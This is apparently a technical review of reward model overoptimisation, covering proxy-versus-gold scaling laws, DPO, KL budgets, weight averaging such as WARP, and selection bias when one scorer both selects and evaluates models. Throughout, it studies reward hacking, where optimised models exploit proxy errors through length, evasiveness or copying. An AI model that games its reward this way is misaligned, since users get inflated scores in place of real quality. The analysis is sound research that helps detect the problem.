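"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The paper used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy has the same role as the search scorer in a weight-space search.

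They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, the latter mostly without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a similar experiment, treats this formula as an upper bound, because selection changes a model's output less when the model repeats itself and offers fewer distinct answers to choose from.

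In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. With d for the square root of KL, and scores shifted so that the original model gets zero, they found that these formulas fit the gold scores well:

```
best-of-n:                gold score = d(a - b d)
reinforcement learning:   gold score = d(a - b log d)
```

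The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how soon the improvement stops.

Take the best-of-n form with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and suppose that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for every unit of d:

| d | KL | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
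| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 6.0 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where the KL is 6.25. By d = 5 it has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy score has doubled since the peak. Best-of-n would need about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach the peak and roughly 200 billion to reach d = 5, so in practice it would run out of compute long before losing all its gains.

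In the reinforcement-learning form, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at a d of about 4.5, or a KL of about 20, and returns to zero at a KL of about 148. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using results only up to n = 1,000, also correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

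One of their examples shows the kind of answer a proxy can select. A proxy with 12 million parameters scores answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it selects "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selects a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and at n = 30,000 it selects a tolerable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

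Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is random error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the real share of a proxy gain equals the gold variance divided by the total variance. When the gold score and noise have equal variance, half of every gain is real. The noise inflates the reported gain, but the gold score still goes up whenever the proxy score does.

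A fall needs another explanation, and they think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, which fits this account if larger models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

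### A KL penalty can improve the wrong curve

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The gold score depended only on the KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Someone who plotted only the proxy score against KL would have concluded that the KL penalty improved the trade-off, but it raised only the proxy score. The result comes from one setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings. Still, it shows that a better KL-reward front doesn't always mean a better model, even when both runs use the same original model and reward model.

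A limit on KL can still prevent harm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge, because it restricts how much damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't fix the proxy. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training drops the KL penalty, on the view that good reasoning may require a model to move far from its starting point.

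Fronts can also mislead because of how KL is measured. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies β to draw fronts for its own method, DAR, and several rivals, and concludes that DAR gets more reward with less KL. But DAR penalises distance from a blend of the original model and the current one, and the paper plots a KL for DAR that is blended in the same way. A lower value therefore does not necessarily mean that DAR stayed closer to the original model.

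### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

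Rafailov et al. (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to compare each summary with one from the dataset. As KL increased, the win rate typically rose and then fell. Models with a loose limit on KL (low β) often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

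The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL fits about as well as the formula, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases than that the curve includes a logarithmic term.

The smallest models moved furthest from the original model and got worse soonest, while the largest ones trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model made almost no difference to when quality peaked, though they compared only two sizes. The results may be compatible because in DPO the language model also acts as the reward model. Its implied reward for a response is β times the log-ratio of its probability to the original model's. A larger language model is therefore also a larger reward model, and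 in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, quality declined less with larger reward models.

Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to explain how this training can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which the first answer is preferred to the second and one in which the second is preferred to the first. The training objective is met if those two answers are equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time meets it, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in neither comparison.

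The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that over-optimisation has remained "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

If moving too far is harmful, it would be useful to know how far is too far for a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward:

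Δ ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- Δ is the average gain in gold reward over the original model.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses.
- K is the KL budget, the furthest the model may move on average.
- M is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
- p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A KL budget of K nats allows roughly the best of e^K responses, so the gain in reward can't exceed σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the curve, which is a straight line when reward is plotted against the square root of KL.

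But choosing the best response requires knowing which one it is. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain nothing about the others. Once e^K is larger than 2pM, a bigger KL budget only widens the choice among responses of unknown quality, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of M.

Suppose p is 0.01. With 1,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about 3.0 nats and the gain is at most 2.5σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Using 300 times as much data therefore raises the budget by a factor of less than three and the limit on the gain by a factor of about 1.7. Each further doubling of the data adds at most 0.7 nats to the budget.

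The bound shows only that gains stop, not when quality will fall. A reward model can also generalise from one response to similar ones, whereas in the simplified model each response has to appear in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough allowance for how well data carry over between prompts, but nobody can look up its value for a real dataset. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the budget grows than for choosing a specific budget.

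To test the predicted growth, they repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

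For the smallest proxy trained on noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The peaks clearly grow very slowly with the amount of data, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the two curves are indistinguishable for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better.

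An idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which gives more weight to responses with higher proxy scores, produced similar results to best-of-n. The experiments didn't involve training a language model or using human preferences. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so increasing M meant adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

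### Why the proxy curve cannot show the turning point

In each of these experiments, researchers found the peak by using something other than the score they were optimising. The worked example shows why they had to. Its proxy score is a straight line, 1.2 times d, while its gold score peaks at d = 2.5 with b = 0.2 and would peak at d = 10 with b = 0.05. The proxy line could be the same in both cases, so a researcher who had only that line couldn't tell whether a model at d = 5 had gained 3.75 points of real quality or none.

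Looking for a bend in the proxy curve doesn't reveal where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted their proxy scores satisfactorily, and those scores kept rising well past the gold peak. Reusing a turning point from another experiment isn't safe either, because the turning point depends on the reward model's size, its data and the optimisation method.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated ratings of responses to try to predict, before any optimisation, how much people will gain when a model moves a small distance toward a proxy's preferences. The prediction may reduce the evaluation a team needs afterwards, but it still requires information from outside the proxy.

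### Equal KL does not mean equal exploitation

Two methods that produce models with the same KL may have put different amounts of pressure on the reward model, because KL doesn't measure that pressure. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer to a prompt 2% of the time and the steered model always gives it. The KL for that prompt is log 50, or 3.9 nats, whether the answer is good or bad.

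A model can also change in ways unrelated to reward. It might start using one of two equally good phrasings more often, which increases KL without changing any score. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning used KL very differently. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's model, and KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A KL of 10 could therefore be past the gold score's peak for best-of-n but well before it for reinforcement learning.

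The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, and later reached a higher peak gold score. Matching models by proxy score is fairer than matching them by KL, but a second scorer is still needed.

### Fronts for averaged weights

Merged models worsen the problem because averaging weights lowers KL very effectively. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this. Unlike Rewarded Soups, which has the same lead author, it aims for a better trade-off between one reward and KL.

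WARP first trains two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, penalising each for its distance from a running average of its own recent weights, so the limit on movement loosens as training goes on. It then merges the copies along an arc, which preserves the size of the changes made by training. Finally, it averages the merged model with the starting model. Varying the proportions of the two across their full range produces a whole KL-reward front without further training.

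On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, these fronts were consistently above the curves from the reinforcement-learning runs. That result is more substantial than the fronts' bulge above a straight line, which is expected if reward grows in proportion to the distance moved from the start and KL grows with the square of that distance. Going halfway back to the start then keeps half the reward but only a quarter of the KL.

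The result is less clear as evidence of quality, because the reward model used to plot the front was also used in training. Ramé and colleagues say that they used the largest reward model available, so they had no stronger one to use as a control, and that theirs is accurate only at low KL.

The merged copies also shared that reward model and differed only in the order of their training prompts. Averaging tends to cancel changes found in only one copy, many of which add to KL without increasing reward. It is less likely to cancel what both copies learned. If the reward model overrates long answers, both copies probably learned to write them. A merged model could then exploit the reward model as much as either copy does, at a lower KL. Its point would be further left on the chart, and an observer might mistake it for the safer model.

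The opposite is also possible, since averaging may remove exploits that only one copy found. To tell which happened, researchers would have to score several points on both curves with a held-out judge and compare how much of the reward gain remains for the merged and unmerged models.

WARP's other evaluations suggest that some of its gains are real. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model, reinforcement learning with only WARP's first stage scored 0.07, on a scale where a tie counts as zero and "slightly better" as 0.5. One full round of WARP scored 0.13. Ramé and colleagues then ran four more rounds, starting each from a point on the previous round's front. The front measured with the reward model improved in all five rounds, though by less towards the end. The scores against Mixtral for rounds two to five were 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02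 may be noise, so the later rounds may not have done any harm, but the comparisons give no evidence that the last two improvements in the front made the answers better.

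## Why the search scorer cannot confirm its own gains

WARP's last two rounds raised the reward-model score, but the comparisons with Mixtral showed no sign of better answers. A search can produce this result even when it works as intended. A candidate model can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### The argument

The case against using one scorer for both selection and evaluation has three premises and a conclusion:

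1. The search scorer makes errors, and the errors differ from one candidate to another.
2. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates keeps them partly because their errors are favourable.
3. The same errors recur when the same scorer evaluates the candidates that the search kept.
4. Therefore the reported gain is, on average, larger than the real gain.

Take four candidate models:

| Candidate | True quality | Scorer's error | Score |
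|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The scorer's errors add up to zero, so it is right on average: the average candidate has a quality of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. The search keeps B, which has a score of 1.2 but a quality of only 0.6. The reported gain over the average candidate is therefore 0.7, while the real gain is 0.1. Keeping A would have given a real gain of 0.5. Scoring B again with the same scorer gives 1.2 again, so this check does not reveal the error.

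The first premise is hard to dispute for learned reward models. The judgments of the two used for the Bone Soups results on helpfulness and harmlessness differ from those of annotators on more than a quarter of test comparisons. But the errors must also vary across models. If a scorer overrates every model by 0.3, including the starting model, the error changes neither which model is chosen nor the measured gain.

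The second premise follows from picking a maximum and doesn't require an adversarial model or a search designed to find the scorer's weaknesses.

The third premise is the most debatable, because some errors come from the prompts used in the search and disappear on new prompts.

The conclusion is about averages, so a single search may by chance keep a candidate that the scorer underrates. The real gain can also be nonzero, as it is in the example.

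An evaluation that reuses the search scorer can still show that the method failed, because the searched model may not beat its starting point on new prompts. So the evaluation isn't strictly circular, though people often call it that. But it can't show that the scorer scores the kind of answer the method produces too highly. This limitation matters only for claim (c) from the first section, that users get more of the quality the objective is named after.

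### Fresh prompts and a fresh scorer

A candidate's average score on the search prompts has three parts:

```
score on the search prompts  =  true quality over all prompts
                              + scorer's average error over all prompts
                              + luck of the particular prompts
```

The third part is ordinary overfitting. With only fifty prompts, a candidate may score well because those fifty happen to suit it. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite sample. Searching with 100 times as many prompts reduces the typical size of this luck to a tenth. Evaluating on new prompts removes the bias altogether, because a candidate's luck on them is independent of the luck that got it selected.

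Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the part of the gain that comes from the scorer's own errors. If a harmlessness scorer overrates evasive answers and the search kept an evasive model, the model will also give evasive answers to the new prompts, and the scorer will overrate those too. Only a different judge that doesn't share the error can expose it.

A scorer's error carries over to new prompts when it concerns a model's habits, such as the length, tone or confidence of its answers. If the scorer misreads one odd sentence in one answer, that error won't help the model later, because the model writes different answers to different prompts.

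### How large the inflation is

A simple statistical model gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Let T be a candidate's true quality, E the scorer's error and P = T + E the score. Assume that T and E are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations s_T and s_E. The standard deviation of the score is then s_P = √(s_T² + s_E²). The search draws n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest P.

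The expected score of the winner is s_P × m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. To find the winner's true quality, use the split mentioned in the previous section: on average, a fraction s_T² / s_P² of any score is real. Multiplying gives:

```
expected score of the winner     =  s_P × m_n
expected quality of the winner   =  (s_T² / s_P) × m_n
expected error of the winner     =  (s_E² / s_P) × m_n
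```

With 1,000 candidates, the expected highest standardized score, m_n, is about 3.24. If true quality and scorer error each have a standard deviation of 1 (s_T = s_E = 1), the scores have a standard deviation s_P of 1.41. The reported gain is then 4.58, of which 2.29 is real and the other half is scorer error.

The next table keeps n at 1,000 and s_T at 1, and varies the size of the errors:

| s_E | Reported gain | Real gain | Real share |
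|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 80% |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 20% |

A less accurate scorer gives a larger reported gain but a smaller real one. Its errors spread the scores out, which puts the highest score further above the average, and they also make the search worse at finding the best candidate.

A researcher who has only the winning score also can't tell from the size of the reported gain whether the scorer works. Suppose all 1,000 candidates are equally good, so s_T is 0, and let s_E be 1. The reported gain is 3.24, but the real gain is zero. With a perfect scorer and s_T at 1, the reported gain is also 3.24, and all of it is real.

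Trying more candidates widens the gap between the reported gain and the real gain, though the real share stays the same. With s_T and s_E both at 1, ten candidates give a reported gain of 2.18 and a real gain of 1.09, whereas 10,000 candidates give 5.45 and 2.72.

Equal values for s_T and s_E are not an extreme assumption. In this model they mean that the scorer orders a random pair of candidates correctly 75% of the time, close to the 72.6% and 73.7% agreement with annotators that Xie and colleagues report for their two reward models. Those percentages can't be used directly in the formula, however. They describe single answers, while a weight-space search compares averages over many prompts, which removes a lot of error. The candidates may also differ much less in true quality than two random answers do, which makes the remaining error matter more. Inconsistent annotators also cause some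 of the disagreement.

Anyone who reports gains on the search scorer can reasonably argue that the inflation may be small. If s_E is 0.2 and s_T is 1, about 96% of the gain is real. The inflation could well be that small when a search starts from a poor model and fixes an obvious fault. But showing this requires estimating s_E, which takes human ratings or some other evidence about true quality.

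Using several reward models in the search helps if their errors are independent. Liu and colleagues list averaging over an ensemble among the practical defences against reward hacking, where a model gets high rewards without being correspondingly good. Averaging four such scorers, each with an s_E of 1, reduces the combined s_E to 0.5, which raises the real share from 50% to 80%. But the ensemble still has errors, and because it is now the search scorer, its score for the winner is inflated too.

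Fresh prompts remove only part of the optimism from the search. Suppose the same model also includes prompt luck as a third independent part with a standard deviation of 1, and s_T and s_E are also 1. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is 5.61 on the search prompts and 3.74 on new prompts, while its expected true quality is 1.87. The score on new prompts is a third lower but still twice the real gain, so a researcher who sees the drop might wrongly think that the evaluation has removed all the optimism.

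Real searches don't draw independent candidates. Neighbouring points in weight space behave alike, so 1,000 of them offer less choice than 1,000 independent models would. But a search that builds each round on the last round's winners can reach scores that random drawing almost never would. The figures above illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be used to correct published results.

### What it takes for quality to fall

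In this model, the winner's expected quality always rises with n unless the candidates are all equally good. So the model explains an inflated gain but not the over-optimisation described in the previous section. Gao and colleagues take a fall in quality to mean that either the noise has a different distribution or something else is causing it.

Rare, very large errors are enough to make the real gain fall as the search considers more candidates. Suppose s_T and s_E are still 1, but one candidate in a thousand also triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its quality. With 100 candidates, the search usually finds no faulty ones, and the expected real gain is about 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, it finds and selects a faulty one about 63% of the time, and the expected real gain drops to about 1.0. Errors unrelated to quality can cancel a gain, but on average they can't make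 the winner worse than a randomly chosen candidate.

For that, the errors have to favour bad candidates. Let c be the covariance between T and E, which is negative when the scorer tends to overrate poor models and underrate good ones. The real fraction of a score becomes:

(s_T² + c) / (s_T² + s_E² + 2c)

If s_T = 1, s_E = 2 and c = −1.5, this fraction is −0.25 and s_P is again 1.41. With 1,000 candidates, the reported gain is 4.58, as in the first example, but the winner's true quality is 1.15 below average. A published gain of 4.58 could therefore reflect a real gain of 2.29 or a real loss of 1.15.

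Training on the dataset described in the first section may make a harmlessness scorer rate gibberish highly, and such a scorer could have errors of this kind. Gao and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which a proxy that ignores some relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses.

A false cue doesn't always make answers worse. Gao and colleagues describe a case where long answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better, so the effect resembles that of noise.

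A fixed negative covariance would make quality fall from the start, but in the gold-and-proxy curves quality rises first. For quality to rise and then fall, the scorer's errors must change as the search moves away from the starting model and into unfamiliar answers. A reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore offers limited reassurance. Liu and colleagues argue that the important error is the one on the answers optimisation chooses, which may have been rare or absent in the data.

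Collecting new human comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retraining the reward model on them should help with this second problem. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to several rounds of retraining, under simplifying assumptions. More rounds reduced the term that makes quality fall but did not change the part of the gap that they attribute to noise.

### When methods share a scorer

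When a paper uses the same scorer for every method, the scorer's errors affect them all. The ranking is still fair if the methods select equally hard on the scorer and its errors vary equally among their candidates. Selection then inflates each method's score by the same amount, so the inflation cancels when the methods are compared.

Comparing reported gains can mislead when only one method uses the scorer to select its model. Suppose method X produces a single model with a real gain of 1.5 and never uses the scorer to choose anything, so its expected reported gain is also 1.5. Method Y keeps the best-scoring of ten candidates. If the standard deviations of real gain (s_T) and scorer error (s_E) are both 1, Y has an expected reported gain of 2.18 and an expected real gain of 1.09. Y wins the published comparison by 0.68, although X is really better by 0.41.

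Researchers already accept this reasoning for best-of-n sampling. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO that trains a separate model for each preference vector. One task was answering questions from a supplied wiki passage, with reward models for relevance, factuality, completeness and overall preference. In the best-of-n baseline, the same reward models picked the answers and scored them. Zhou and colleagues call this baseline "an unfair oracle", report that it scored far above the other methods, and leave it out of the main comparison.

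Best-of-n is an extreme case because it uses the scorer to select an answer to every test question. The scorer then grades the answer it has just chosen, so even an error about one odd sentence counts in the method's favour, and fresh prompts don't help. A weight-space search selects a model, which then writes new answers, so only the scorer's errors about the model's habits carry over. This is a difference of degree, so if selection by the scorer disqualifies best-of-n from a comparison on that scorer, a search over thousands of weight settings deserves at least some of the same suspicion.

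MODPO and MORLHF, the two methods that stayed in the comparison, had also used some of the scoring models. MORLHF applies reinforcement learning to a weighted sum of the rewards. In the two-objective experiments, it optimised directly for both reward models that later scored it. MODPO used only one of them, to adjust its training objective, and learned the other objective directly from the human comparisons. Any inflation therefore probably favoured MORLHF, yet MODPO scored higher, which shows that checking how much each method used the scoring models can strengthen a result as well as weaken it.

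Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training data) and, to keep the charts readable, left out results that weren't on any front. The plotted points were therefore chosen from many checkpoints by their scores on the evaluation prompts, and those scores also partly reflect luck with those prompts.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, two public reward models relabelled 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, the language models learned from those labels, and the same reward models scored the results. Reusing them did not inflate the scores, because the labelling models define what counts as good within the experiment. In the other safety experiment, the language models learned from real human preferences. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy ruled out rating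 how well an answer served a harmful request. For the question-answering task, they reused the reward models for scoring to avoid the cost of GPT evaluations. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

### One frozen judge

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a more deliberate case for using a single scorer throughout. They train dialogue models on two objectives, practical help and emotional quality. MINT selects answers for training and doesn't search over weights, but the evaluation problem is the same. For each turn in a conversation, they sample eight replies and have a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, score each one on both objectives. For DPO, they prefer the reply whose weaker score is highest and reject the one whose weaker score is lowest. The same judge, with the same instructions, then scores the trained model.

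On 406 turns from 30 new emotional-support conversations, the average of the weaker score rose from 0.37 for the starting model to 0.64. Tu and colleagues describe this as surpassing human experts because the judge also gave the human supporters' replies lower scores.

The argument for this design is that it makes models comparable. The judge's weights never change and it always gives the same score to the same input, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from a change in the judge. This is a real advantage, because if a team updated its judge between training and evaluation, or used different judges for different models, nobody could interpret the differences. The design is also a sound test of whether training on the selected replies moves a model in the direction of the selection, and the result shows that it does.

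For results to be comparable, the same judge must score every model, but it need not be the judge that selected the training data. A second frozen judge, used only for the final scoring of every model, would make the results just as comparable without giving one model an advantage. Tu and colleagues report neither a second judge nor human ratings of the outputs.

The comparison with human experts is the most exposed to this problem. Training moved the MINT model toward replies that this judge rates highly, while the human supporters wrote for the person they were talking to. If the judge gives high scores to, say, replies that explicitly acknowledge feelings and then make a specific suggestion, the trained model will learn to do both every time. That may be good support, or it may only match the scoring instructions, which list validation of emotions and a usable next step as criteria.

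Two other pieces of evidence in the paper look stronger than they are. The p-value for the improvement, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, makes luck in the choice of prompts a very unlikely explanation, but it would be just as small if the whole improvement came from a habit that the judge overrates. Tu and colleagues also infer from falling validation loss and steady reward margins that the model wasn't over-optimising. But the same judge labels the validation examples, so a low loss means that the model has learned to predict the judge's choices on new conversations, whether or not those choices are right.

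The judge was tested on whether it follows its instructions. In a price negotiation, it scored the curt reply "$7, and we have a deal" about 0.65 for the deal and 0.25 for warmth, and it scored a warm surrender higher for warmth than for the deal. This supports the judge's accuracy on clear-cut examples, but score inflation depends on how accurate the judge is on the replies that training makes common.

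Results that go against the method are easier to trust, because the inflation favours the method. In full ten-turn support conversations with a simulated user, MINT averaged 0.292 on the weaker score, while the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on support conversations, averaged 0.315. MINT started well ahead, but the original model had caught up by the fifth turn. If MINT has no overall advantage even under the judge that selected the training data, it is unlikely to have a large one under a neutral judge.

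### The appeal to standard practice

He and colleagues, who propose MOC (multi-objective control), acknowledge that human evaluation "would provide stronger evidence". They say they follow standard practice by using reward models as a proxy for human preferences, since reward models learn from human comparisons. Their description implies that the reward models used in training also produce the reported scores.

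Following common practice lets readers compare a new method with older ones, and it avoids the expense of human evaluation. Testing four methods at eleven preference settings each, with 100 prompts per setting, would already produce 4,400 answers to read. But common practice doesn't make the scores more accurate. The second part of the defence, that reward models learn from human comparisons, supports their accuracy on answers like those the annotators saw. The optimised model's answers may differ from those, for the reasons given above.

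How much this matters depends on which of MOC's results is in question. MOC's scores follow the stated preferences with a rank correlation of 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. MORLHF also gets 1.00 on both, and Rewarded Soups gets 1.00 and 0.96. These figures support claim (b) but hardly separate MOC from those two baselines.

The claim that MOC is better rests mainly on hypervolume:

| Objectives | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
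|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |

Hypervolume rises with the scores, so score inflation could affect these comparisons. MOC uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward-model scores directly. Rewards-in-Context learns by imitating text labelled with scores, so it probably optimizes the scores less strongly, and its comparison with MOC needs the most caution. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups also use reinforcement learning on the reward models, which makes their comparisons with MOC fairer, but one training run can still optimize the scores more strongly than another. MORLHF also had only five preference settings to MOC's eleven, and extra points can raise a hypervolume but never lower it.

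Some or all of MOC's very large lead on humour and helpfulness may still be real. Re-scoring the same answers with a held-out judge could test this without any new training.

### When the scorer is the objective

The search scorer can confirm its own gains when the score is exactly what the user wants, because it then has no error for the search to select. For example, someone who asks for answers under 100 words wants a low word count, and a word counter measures exactly that. Researchers can use the counter both to choose the weights and to report the result. Only chance in the choice of prompts can inflate the gain, so testing on fresh prompts is enough to confirm it.

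The same holds for some tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. Liu and colleagues observe that these verifiable rewards are often less noisy than learned ones but usually capture a narrow idea of quality, leaving out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Even a test suite is only a proxy for correct software, unless passing the tests is itself the goal. A search may find programs that pass the tests but fail elsewhere.

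He and colleagues choose to control reward scores, partly because the loss that reinforcement learning minimises is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Their evaluation is sound if control means control of those scores. But the paper calls its objectives humour, helpfulness and harmlessness, and presents the method as a way to meet users' expectations. Users have reason to care about a reward score only as a sign of those qualities.

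It isn't always obvious which kind of scorer a paper uses. Zhou and colleagues' relevance, factuality and completeness rewards are all learned models, although they call them "rule-based", which suggests something like a word counter. The factuality reward, for example, is a classifier trained on errors that annotators had marked, so it can be wrong like any other reward model. It gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence.

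Zhou and colleagues also found that their models sometimes copied passages from the source text when factuality or completeness had a high weight. A copied passage contains no invented facts, so a high factuality score for it is correct. It would satisfy a user who only wanted to avoid false statements but not one who wanted the passage explained, even though both would have asked for factuality.

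## How strongly different weight-space searches select on the scorer

A learned scorer inflates a search's reported gain more when the search compares more candidates and when the scorer's errors vary more across those candidates. Methods that steer a model through its weights differ widely in both respects. Rewarded Soups can merge its experts without comparing any candidates, while a search that evolves adapters may score more than a thousand.

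### Fixed coefficients

When the preference vector directly sets the merging coefficients, the user gets the resulting mixture regardless of its score, so merging adds no selection bias. Plotting all eleven mixtures from a sweep doesn't add any either.

The experts are trained with reinforcement learning, which is a much stronger search than picking from a list because each update moves the weights toward whatever the reward model scores higher. If the harmlessness expert has learned to give vague answers because its reward model overrates them, a mixture containing 30% of that expert will probably be a little vague too, and the same reward model will overrate it. Fixed mixing therefore avoids selection at the merging step but keeps any exploitation of the reward model that the experts learned in training.

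### Coefficients fitted to a person's choices

People often find it easier to choose between two outputs than to state numerical weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer the weights from such choices with a method they call Bayesian Pairwise Merging. For each pair of outputs, they compute the difference in every reward and rescale the differences so that the largest has size 1. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a weighted sum of these differences, then gives the probability that the person prefers output A:

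P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · d / τ)

Here d is the list of rescaled differences, w is the person's unknown weights, and τ reflects how consistently the person follows them. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, differences of 1 and −0.5, and τ at 0.25, the probability is σ(2.5), or 92%. The method starts from a prior that treats all rewards alike, updates it with the observed choices, and uses the posterior mean of w as the merging coefficients. With no observed choices, it returns an even mixture.

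Shen and colleagues merge 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories, using between 10 and 500 comparisons. Each fit produces one merged model, and they don't use a scorer to choose among alternatives. Ten comparisons can't determine 29 weights, so overfitting is possible, but the prior keeps poorly determined weights from moving far.

Most of the readers are simulated by language models playing roles, such as an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent finding first. The same model, with the same description, supplies the choices and then judges the merged model on new inputs. With 100 comparisons, the merged model beat the even mixture in 91.7% of decided judgments on radiology summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. This is a sound test of whether the method learns the simulated reader's preferences, because the simulated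 reader defines the target, but it is weaker evidence about real doctors.

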